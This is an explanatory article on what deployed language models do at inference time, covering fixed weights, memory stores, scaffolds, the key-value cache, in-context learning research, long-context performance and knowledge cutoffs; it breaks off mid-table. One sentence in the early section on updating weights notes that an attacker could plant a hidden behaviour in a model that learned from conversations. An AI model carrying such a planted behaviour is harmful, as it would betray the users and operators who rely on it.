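# What deployed large language models do at inference time: fixed weights, static knowledge and agent scaffolding

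## What is fixed and what can change in a deployed language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Each model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Users may still see a chatbot accept a correction, recall a name from last week, or seem to get worse for a month, but most of these changes happen outside the weights.

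A bookkeeper asks a chatbot to draft payment reminders, and it writes the due dates in American order, with the month first. The bookkeeper objects, and the chatbot puts the day first for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation the next morning, it puts the month first again. A colleague makes the same correction with the product's memory feature switched on, and the next morning the chatbot puts the day first without being asked. Both people use the same model, but the memory feature carried the colleague's correction over to the next day.

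### The parts of a deployed system

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of these numbers plus the code that interprets and uses them. The model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

Pretraining is the first stage of setting the weights. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions improve. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it more or less at random, but it later learns to continue with "right", "around" or "back". In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample answers, human ratings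 and tasks that a computer can mark, so that the model follows instructions and behaves as they intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The report includes among these techniques letting a model use more computing power on each answer, which does not change the weights.

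A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights, which a company can test, serve to users or replace. Inference means running a checkpoint to produce output. This reads the weights but does not change them. The context window is the text the model can take into account in one call, up to a maximum number of tokens. It can include standing instructions, the conversation so far and documents the user has attached.

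The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools and controls what goes into the context window and when to call the model again. The system is everything the user interacts with, including the model, the scaffold, the tools, any stores of notes or documents, the filters and the permissions. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues similarly distinguish an AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. In everyday speech, "ChatGPT" and "Claude" can mean either the model or the system, which causes a lot of confusion about whether chatbots learn.

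Answers can also vary when nothing has changed. Several continuations of a sentence are usually plausible, and the choice among them is partly random, so the same checkpoint can answer the same question differently on different days. A single better answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned.

### From training to release, and back

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order in which developers train, freeze, evaluate and deploy a model. Users then work with that checkpoint for months while the company collects feedback and other data, trains and tests a new version, and replaces the old one. The paper gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant whose training ended in January. The assistant does not know the software libraries that came out in March, and it will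 keep making the same mistake in a customer's code, even after a hundred corrections, until the next version is released.

The Initiative notes that companies disclose little about how often they update the model behind a product. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke offers the guess that OpenAI continually trains its current model in the background, partly on output from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and that some of the resulting checkpoints become numbered releases. If so, the model available to users stays fixed between releases while training continues on another copy.

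A deployed model's weights could technically keep changing. As Goedecke points out, a company could keep feeding new conversations into its existing post-training process. Making the model better that way is difficult because people need to watch the training, abandon failed directions and rescue stuck runs. Goedecke expects that without this supervision, the process would probably end with a worse model than it began with. One well-known cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism from early 2026, reports that this was first observed more than 35 years ago in very small networks and persists in large language models. If conversations changed the weights directly, an attacker could also plant a hidden behaviour and wait until someone gave the model access to payments.

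*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, ahead of the computing time required. After release, a checkpoint accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's approval. All of these apply to one exact set of weights. Unlike the other reasons for keeping weights fixed, this one would remain even with better training methods, because an update that improved the model in every respect would still leave the old documents describing a different model.

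### Four places where a change can sit

The rest of the system can change while the weights stay fixed. A change in behaviour may come from the context of one conversation, an external data store, the scaffold's code and settings, or a change to the weights.

| Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the window | That conversation only | Start a new conversation |
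| Outside store (saved notes, documents) | Across conversations, until someone edits or deletes the entry | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Edit or delete the entry and its copies |
| Scaffold code and settings | Until the next change to the software | Users of that version of the product | Restore the earlier version |
| Weights | As long as that checkpoint stays in service | Everyone who uses that checkpoint | Return to an earlier checkpoint; there is no reliable way to remove a single lesson |

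Pacchiardi and colleagues instead classify adaptation by how long it persists: within a session, through a store that outlives the session, or in the system's parameters. They count the connections between an agent's parts as parameters, so a system that rewires its own scaffold falls into the same class as one that changes its weights. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), written for LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, separates model, harness and context. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, a model such as Claude Sonnet is the model, the Claude Code program is the harness, and a project's instruction file is context. However, that file remains on disk between sessions, so it belongs with the outside stores in the table above. Separating the scaffold from both stores and weights is useful because it helps show who can undo a change. The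 user can delete a note, but only the vendor can withdraw a release or a checkpoint.

The places also differ in the resources needed to change them and in how dependable they are. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, ranks weights highest on both, followed by outside memory and then context. Writing to the weights takes the most resources and gives the most stable recall. Notes in a store are easy to write and inspect, but each use depends on the software finding the right note. Text in the context window is the quickest to reach and the first to be lost. A stored note affects an answer only once its content is in the model's input, so a change in a store always works through the context of some later conversation.

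*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether an agent, meaning a model and its scaffold working through many steps, could improve while the model's weights stayed fixed. The agent handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. In one condition it kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. In another, after each failure it was shown the correct sequence of actions once, wrote a short rule into an outside store, and could search for that rule on later attempts. With this store, success across the four rounds reached 2.6 times the no-memory rate for Mistral Large and rose from 24.8% to 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then froze the two stores and swapped them. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points over its own no-memory rate by reading Claude Sonnet 5's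 notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained nearly 7 from Mistral Large's. This is good evidence that the lessons were in the notes, since they helped a different model.

The size of the gains is less certain, because all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, the corrections were always right, and the agent handled the same 97 requests repeatedly. The result shows that notes can stop an agent from repeating a mistake on a recurring request, but not how much they help with unfamiliar requests.

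Undoing a change in a store is simple in principle, but harder when the information has been copied elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete both the conversation and the memory.

Changes to the scaffold are the hardest for a user to recognise, because they can look exactly like a change in the model. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three alterations in the surrounding software:

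- On March 4 engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. They reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 they shipped an update that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Through a bug it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and the model carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. The fix came on April 10.
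- On April 16 they added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, limiting the length of the model's messages. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and they removed the line on April 20.

Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic's staff had trouble finding the causes too, because at first neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the problems. The March 26 bug also shows how the scaffold and the context interact, since a fault in the scaffold did damage by emptying the context. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) calls such losses "harness-level forgetting", in which an update to prompts, memories, tools or routing rules disrupts behaviour that used to be reliable, even though the model is frozen.

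A change in the weights affects everyone who uses the checkpoint, and nobody can read it directly as they could a written note. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but developers have no reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights. They can return to an earlier checkpoint, but they then lose everything else the update brought. Goedecke observes that a lesson in the weights does not move easily to a successor model, whereas the bank agent's written rules passed from one company's model to another's. Developers can confine a change to a single user by training a small add-on set of weights, but Chase reports that in practice they mostly train for a whole agent at once.

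### Does a chatbot learn from use?

In the bookkeeper's conversation, the scaffold included the correction in the text it sent to the model with each later request. The dates changed because of this added text, while the weights stayed the same. The new conversation began without the correction, so the old date format returned. For the colleague, the product had saved a note like "puts the day before the month", and the scaffold placed it in the context window the next morning. If the colleague deletes that note and its source, the American dates will probably come back. If the bookkeeper's dates had become correct overnight with memory off, the possible explanations would have been a new system prompt, a new checkpoint, or chance.

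So a deployed model's weights normally do not change while it is serving users. Transformer notes that telling the model it did a good job leaves them untouched. The sources agree about what happens inside the model, but whether the colleague's chatbot has "learned" anything depends on the definition. Goedecke and Transformer both compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, and neither accepts such notes as real learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues do count them as continual learning, but they exclude the release of a new version because it is a one-off act by the developer rather than an automatic response to experience. Goedecke is willing to call the steady production of new checkpoints continuous learning "in one sense".

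A conversation can still affect the weights later if it is used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train its models on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree. Training produces a new checkpoint for everyone, and one complaint about dates may have no effect on it. Goedecke reports that even deliberate training on a single company's code does not reliably teach a model how that code works.

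Each developer chooses the interval between use and update, which can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases a new checkpoint of its Composer model as often as every five hours and tests each one before users get it.

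## How fixed weights produce and adapt an answer

Each time a language model runs, it takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The software repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, with the same weights, to produce a whole answer.

### One call, step by step

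Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a payment reminder, and the model has so far written "Your invoice is due on". A small program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers stored in the weights. At this point the vector for "due" doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so it is the same in "the invoice is due" and "the baby is due".

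The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all large language models use the transformer design, in which each layer combines attention with a feed-forward network. Attention moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

In the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of the earlier token's value it adds in. The standard formula, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) give it in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, updates the vector e of token j like this:

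eⱼ ← eⱼ + P V softmax(Kᵀqⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the token's query, the columns of K and V hold the keys and values, and P is another weight matrix. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The formula describes one attention head. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their results. In a model that generates text, the result for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones.

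One attention head might carry information from "invoice" to "due", so that the vector for "due" reflects money rather than a birth. The matrices are the same for every text, but how much information a head carries from one word to another depends on the text, so a model with fixed weights can treat the same word differently in different places.

The feed-forward network multiplies each vector by a large matrix, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In most models these matrices hold the majority of the weights. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A second use of softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

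pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or the scaffold chooses. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts probability toward the top token, giving 87%, 12% and 2%, and raising it to 2 spreads probability more evenly, giving 51%, 31% and 19%. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so at that setting the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

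At any temperature above zero, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the answer or when it reaches a length limit.

### What a training step adds

Training starts with the same calculation from tokens to probabilities, called the forward pass. The training text already contains the next token, so the software can measure how badly the model predicted it. The usual measure, the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 90% gives 0.11.

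The software then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives for every weight the amount by which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

Θ₁ = Θ₀ − η ∇L(Θ₀)

Θ₀ stands for the weights before the step, Θ₁ for the weights after it, L for the loss averaged over a batch of text, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers use more elaborate versions, but all of them update the weights. When a model serves a user, there is no correct next token to compare its prediction with, and the software stops after the forward pass.

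As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token and training takes about 6N, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Many current models use only some of their weights for any one token. Inference takes about 2N operations because the forward pass uses each active weight for roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much work as the forward pass because it has to compute how both the weights and the vectors passing between layers affect the model's error. With 70 billion active parameters, a token requires about 140 billion operations at inference and 420 billion in training. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which become significant when the context is long.

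### The key-value cache

To generate the 101st token, the model's attention layers use the keys and values of the 100 tokens before it. Each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which fills the cache, and then adds one entry for each new token.

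The cache can be very large. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers in each head, and 2 bytes per number. Each token needs both a key and a value, so it takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A context of 100,000 tokens then needs about 33 GB of fast memory for a single conversation.

The cache is computed entirely from the weights and the text, so if the provider deletes it, the software can rebuild it by processing the text again, apart from small rounding differences. Providers normally either discard the cache after a call or keep it for a while so that a later request with the same opening text can skip that processing. Reusing the cache affects the price of an agent's repeated calls but does not change the model's weights.

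Long contexts also require more computation. *The Efficiency Frontier* (2026) notes that the computation in standard attention grows with the square of the context length, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 100,000 tokens contains about 5 billion such pairs, and one of 200,000 contains about 20 billion. Each attention head in each layer computes a score for every pair. Some newer models use forms of attention that need less computation in some of their layers.

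### Many users, one copy of the weights

Suppose the illustrative model has 70 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. At 2 bytes each, the weights fill 140 GB. To produce one token, the hardware has to read them all from memory, which for a single user takes much longer than the arithmetic. Hardware that reads 7,000 GB a second needs 20 milliseconds to read the weights, so one user gets about 50 tokens a second.

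If 100 users are waiting, each with 5,000 tokens of context, their caches total 164 GB. The hardware can process all 100 requests as one batch, reading the weights once for all of them. Each pass takes about 43 milliseconds to read the weights and caches, and it produces 100 tokens, one for each user. That is about 2,300 tokens a second.

If each user had their own full copy of the weights, the hardware would have to hold 14,000 GB of weights and read all of it to produce the same 100 tokens. That would take about two seconds, so the 100 users together would get about 50 tokens a second, roughly 2% of the shared rate. Real systems spread a model over many chips and have other limits, but the reason for sharing is the same. Even if providers could safely train a full model for every customer, they would still have a strong incentive to keep personal information in text or in small add-on sets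 of weights.

### Why the same weights give different answers

A temperature of 0 removes the randomness of sampling, but answers to the same prompt can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an open Qwen model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 repetitions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

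Rounding causes this variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When a busy server puts more requests into each batch, its software may split up the sums differently, which shifts the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ too. The number of other users' requests can therefore affect an answer, although their text does not enter into it.

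Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of the two rewritten versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of chips can also change the answer. The problem is worst in models that write out long reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

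The product built around a model can also cause the same question to get different answers. The scaffold may add hidden text, such as a system prompt or a saved note, that differs between users. Some products also choose among several models, for example by sending easy questions to a small, cheap one. Two answers may then come from different sets of weights, although each set is fixed.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

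Text in the context window can give a model a new task. A user might write:

- March 4 → 04/03
- July 19 → 19/07
- May 2 →

A capable model will continue with "02/05" because the two examples make the day-first format the most probable continuation, even though nobody has stated the rule and the weights have not changed. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples or facts in the context window.

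Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) recount in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that researchers noticed in-context learning in OpenAI's GPT-2 and that it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. In what they called few-shot prompting, the GPT-3 team gave the model several solved examples, such as short additions or English phrases with their French translations, followed by a new one to complete. Until then, people usually got a model to do a particular task by training it further on that task. With GPT-3, the same weights could serve for many tasks, and switching tasks took only a new prompt. The method is quick and takes little compute, but Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues note in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that it typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights.

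### Copying and recognising the task

Olsson and colleagues proposed that much of in-context learning comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In the simplest case, two heads in different layers work together. The first copies information about the previous token into each token's vector. The second can then find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's score. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. Induction heads also work on random tokens that never appeared together in training, so they are applying a general rule rather than recalling a familiar phrase.

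The researchers followed 34 models through training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the model's ability to use earlier text, called in-context learning, appeared in the same period. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that the evidence for larger models was mainly correlational.

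Later experiments confirmed that the heads matter, at least for copying patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models and tested them on invented token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But attention is only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the strongest induction head with the feed-forward network in the same layer in eight small models. Removing the network damaged copying at least as much as removing the head.

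Few-shot tasks often need more than copying, since the right answer may not appear in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output works as a compact description of the task. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt with scrambled answers. If the model's chance of answering correctly rose, the head carried information about the task.

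Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Few-shot accuracy dropped sharply when they disabled function vector heads. When they disabled induction heads but spared those that also ranked among the top function vector heads, models above 1 billion weights did about as well as with random heads disabled. The Anthropic results seem to conflict with this because Olsson and colleagues measured something different, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. They also found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads early in training.

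*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how a base model, one without post-training, labels a new sentence after seeing about a dozen labelled examples. The model first works out the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare this class with information stored at the earlier labels and copy the labels that match. These heads work like induction heads, except that they match the class of a whole sentence instead of a repeated token. About two dozen other heads make the most recent label less likely. Both copying and a representation of the task therefore seem to be involved, and the balance between them depends on the task and the size of the model. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies now sell.

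### Does attention carry out gradient descent?

Putting examples in a prompt has an effect much like training on them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that attention performs a form of gradient descent, the weight-updating method described above, within the forward pass.

Von Oswald and colleagues made the case for a simple problem. The prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a new x, and the model has to predict the y that goes with it. An ordinary way to solve this is to fit a straight-line rule y = Wx. Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

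W = (η / N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for the new x is

(η / N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its x matches the new x. An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum if xᵢ is the key, the new x is the query and yᵢ is the value. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent moves W from 0 to 2, which gives a prediction of 6. The head computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

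Von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for a layer of this kind. They then trained small attention-only models on random problems of this type, and a one-layer model learned to match one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Models with more layers could carry out several steps and improve on plain gradient descent. The researchers expected this to explain only a limited part of what happens in full transformers.

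Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raised several objections to extending the claim to real language models:

- The models in the supporting experiments had trained on the same kind of problem that the researchers then tested. Language models train on ordinary text, which is not laid out as a series of problems and answers.
- The construction needs very unusual weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's real matrices are nowhere near this. Another matrix has to vary with the number of examples in the prompt, which fixed weights cannot do.
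- A step of gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Changing the order of eight examples in a prompt did change LLaMA-7B's output.
- When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on a set of examples and compared it with the original model reading the same examples in a prompt, the two behaved differently on three measures of performance.

Some versions of gradient descent take examples one at a time and depend on their order, which weakens the objection about order. The direct comparison is harder to answer, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was an open hypothesis.

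Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a different claim that does hold exactly. Take a simplified transformer block, with attention followed by a feed-forward network whose first matrix is W. Let a be the output of attention without the context, and let δ be the difference that the context makes to it. The block then gives the same output without the context if its first matrix changes by

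ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives W(a + δ), which is what the block computes when the context is present. In this sense, a prompt acts like a temporary change to the weights, but the stored weights stay the same. The formula gives a different ΔW for each token the block processes, so there is no single updated model to save.

Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes from successive tokens have the form of gradient descent. They point out that this follows from simple algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way for some choice of loss. The equivalence therefore does not show that a model is minimizing its error on the user's task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to an architecture closer to a full transformer but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to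 future work.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) lists another explanation, in which the examples serve as evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, and the model draws on patterns it learned from similar documents in pretraining. This could be true alongside the accounts based on attention heads, which describe the parts of the model that carry out the computation.

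### Performance falls as the context grows

A longer context can hold more examples and facts. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models and found that whether this improves their answers depends on what they have to do with the text. The paper distinguishes three abilities: recall, state tracking and pattern learning. Recall means finding a fact that is in the text. State tracking means following a series of changes, for example to work out which cup hides a ball after several swaps. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many earlier ones, such as a chess player's next move from their past games.

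As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly steady, while state tracking declined throughout. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first and then declined, even though each extra example provided more evidence. On state tracking and pattern learning, some models lost up to 80% of their performance at 8,000 tokens.

The leading commercial models in the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at recall with 512,000 tokens, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The researchers had told the models not to use code, so the result concerns how well the forward pass handles a long text without that help. An agent that could write a short program could easily solve the cup problem.

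*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to 1 million tokens. Raising the maximum input length from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Losses ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. The testers cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model, so part of the loss comes from small context windows rather than poor use of the text.

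Huang and colleagues found that retrieval, their term for recall, was one of the abilities that declined most. GPT-5.2's retrieval score dropped from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples stayed at 98. This seems to conflict with the LEAPS result, but the tests differ in length and difficulty. Huang and colleagues tested up to 1 million tokens and used a retrieval task with eight target passages in each text. Current models can easily find one clear fact in a long document, but a user can't infer from this how well they will do on a harder search or a much longer text.

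Longer inputs also reduce accuracy in ordinary office work. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about documents. All 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the decline came from invented answers about things the documents did not contain. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3% to 12%.

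A fact's position in the input matters too. The tests in *General Decision Models* (2026) used inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle. *The Efficiency Frontier* describes two likely causes of such problems, which are that irrelevant passages can compete with the right one and that attention can become diluted. Dilution follows from the softmax formula, in which the attention shares always add up to 1, so each additional token takes a little from the others. Agent developers therefore have good reason to select and shorten what goes into the context window, even when everything would fit.

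### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tokens in these steps are called reasoning tokens, and the model produces them like any others, by running a forward pass and choosing a token. Products often hide this text from the user or show only a summary.

Reasoning tokens help because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token. The illustrative model has 80 layers, so its vectors go through 80 rounds of processing before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model can write down an intermediate result, which later tokens can use through attention. Writing 10,000 reasoning tokens takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations in a model with 70 billion active parameters and adds 3.3 GB to the key-value cache.

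Training a model to reason changes its weights, but this happens before release. While the model is answering, its reasoning changes only the context. If the scaffold later removes that reasoning, as Claude Code did because of the March bug, the model can no longer use it.

More reasoning does not always give a better answer. Yen and colleagues let several open models write between 8,000 and 32,000 extra tokens on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Scores sometimes improved from 8,000 to 16,000 extra tokens, then levelled off. Several reasoning models did worse than the base models they were trained from. These were open models under a fixed limit, so larger commercial models may make better use of the extra tokens.

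The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. A Qwen model with about 30 billion weights listed the cup swaps one by one and used up its allowance around swap 817, before giving an answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to predict market movements from a long series of examples. It found that the answer in two of them was the same as the last number in the data, treated this as the rule without checking the other examples, and answered wrongly.

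## What a model knows and where its knowledge stops

A model can name the capital of Australia without a search tool or a document in its context window. The answer is stored in its weights, as a by-product of training to predict text. The training data ends at a cutoff date before the model's release and often contains little about the last months before the cutoff, so the model tends to know less about those months than about earlier periods.

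### How facts get into the weights

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". After "The capital of Australia is", a model early in training might give "Canberra" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. The training step changes many weights very slightly so that "Canberra" becomes more likely after those words. Thousands of other documents state the same fact in different words, and training on each moves the weights in a similar direction. By the end of training, the probability may have reached 95%, for a loss of 0.05.

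A fact that appears in only one document gets only a few training steps, and training on later text can undo part of their effect. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both a quiz question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about a quarter of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than half when there were around ten thousand. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of these documents. It did worse on the matching questions, which suggests that the documents caused the difference.

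A model's ability to recall a fact also depends on the direction in which its training text states it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. A database that held the pair could answer both questions, but the model had learned to continue text, and far more text names the celebrity first and then the parent.

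The calculation also produces a probability for every token whether or not the model has learned the relevant fact. If someone asks where an obscure nineteenth-century surveyor was born, the most probable continuation may be a town that suits the period and profession but is probably wrong. Post-training can teach a model to decline such questions, but this is a separate skill from knowing more. Anthropic (2026) tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting them look anything up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5 and also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often.

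### Locating and editing a stored fact

If the weights hold a fact, researchers should be able to find it and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle", and recorded the vectors at every token and layer. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave that answer. Then they copied the recorded vectors back into the noisy run, a few at a time, to see which ones restored "Seattle". One group that restored it was in the middle layers, at the last token of the landmark's name, where the feed-forward networks accounted for most of the effect.

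Their editing method, ROME, changes a single matrix W in one of those networks. Let k be the vector that W receives when the model processes the landmark's name, and let v be the output that would lead to the new answer. The simplest change that produces v is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²,

because multiplying (W + ΔW) by k gives v. This has the same form as the temporary change that Dherin and colleagues derived for a prompt, except that the editor saves it. ROME uses a more careful version that disturbs the matrix's output for other inputs as little as possible. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed it in Rome in differently worded prompts as well.

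Two later papers limit what we can conclude from such an edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing the layer where tracing located a fact barely helped predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a matrix can override an answer, but not that the fact was stored there. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models also updated facts that follow from the edited one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. The editing methods often failed these tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

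These experiments used models much smaller than the ones companies sell now, but the difficulty of carrying an edit through to its consequences applies directly to keeping a model up to date. An election changes who holds an office, who sits in the cabinet, which policies are in force and who "the former minister" refers to, and editing one of these associations in a model leaves the others unchanged.

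### Stated cutoff, effective cutoff and release date

The release date is the day users first get the model. The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes as the limit of the model's training data or knowledge. The effective cutoff is the cutoff that tests show, and it can differ between kinds of text.

Three models from September 2026 show how far apart the first two dates can be. The gaps below start at the end of the stated month.

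| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
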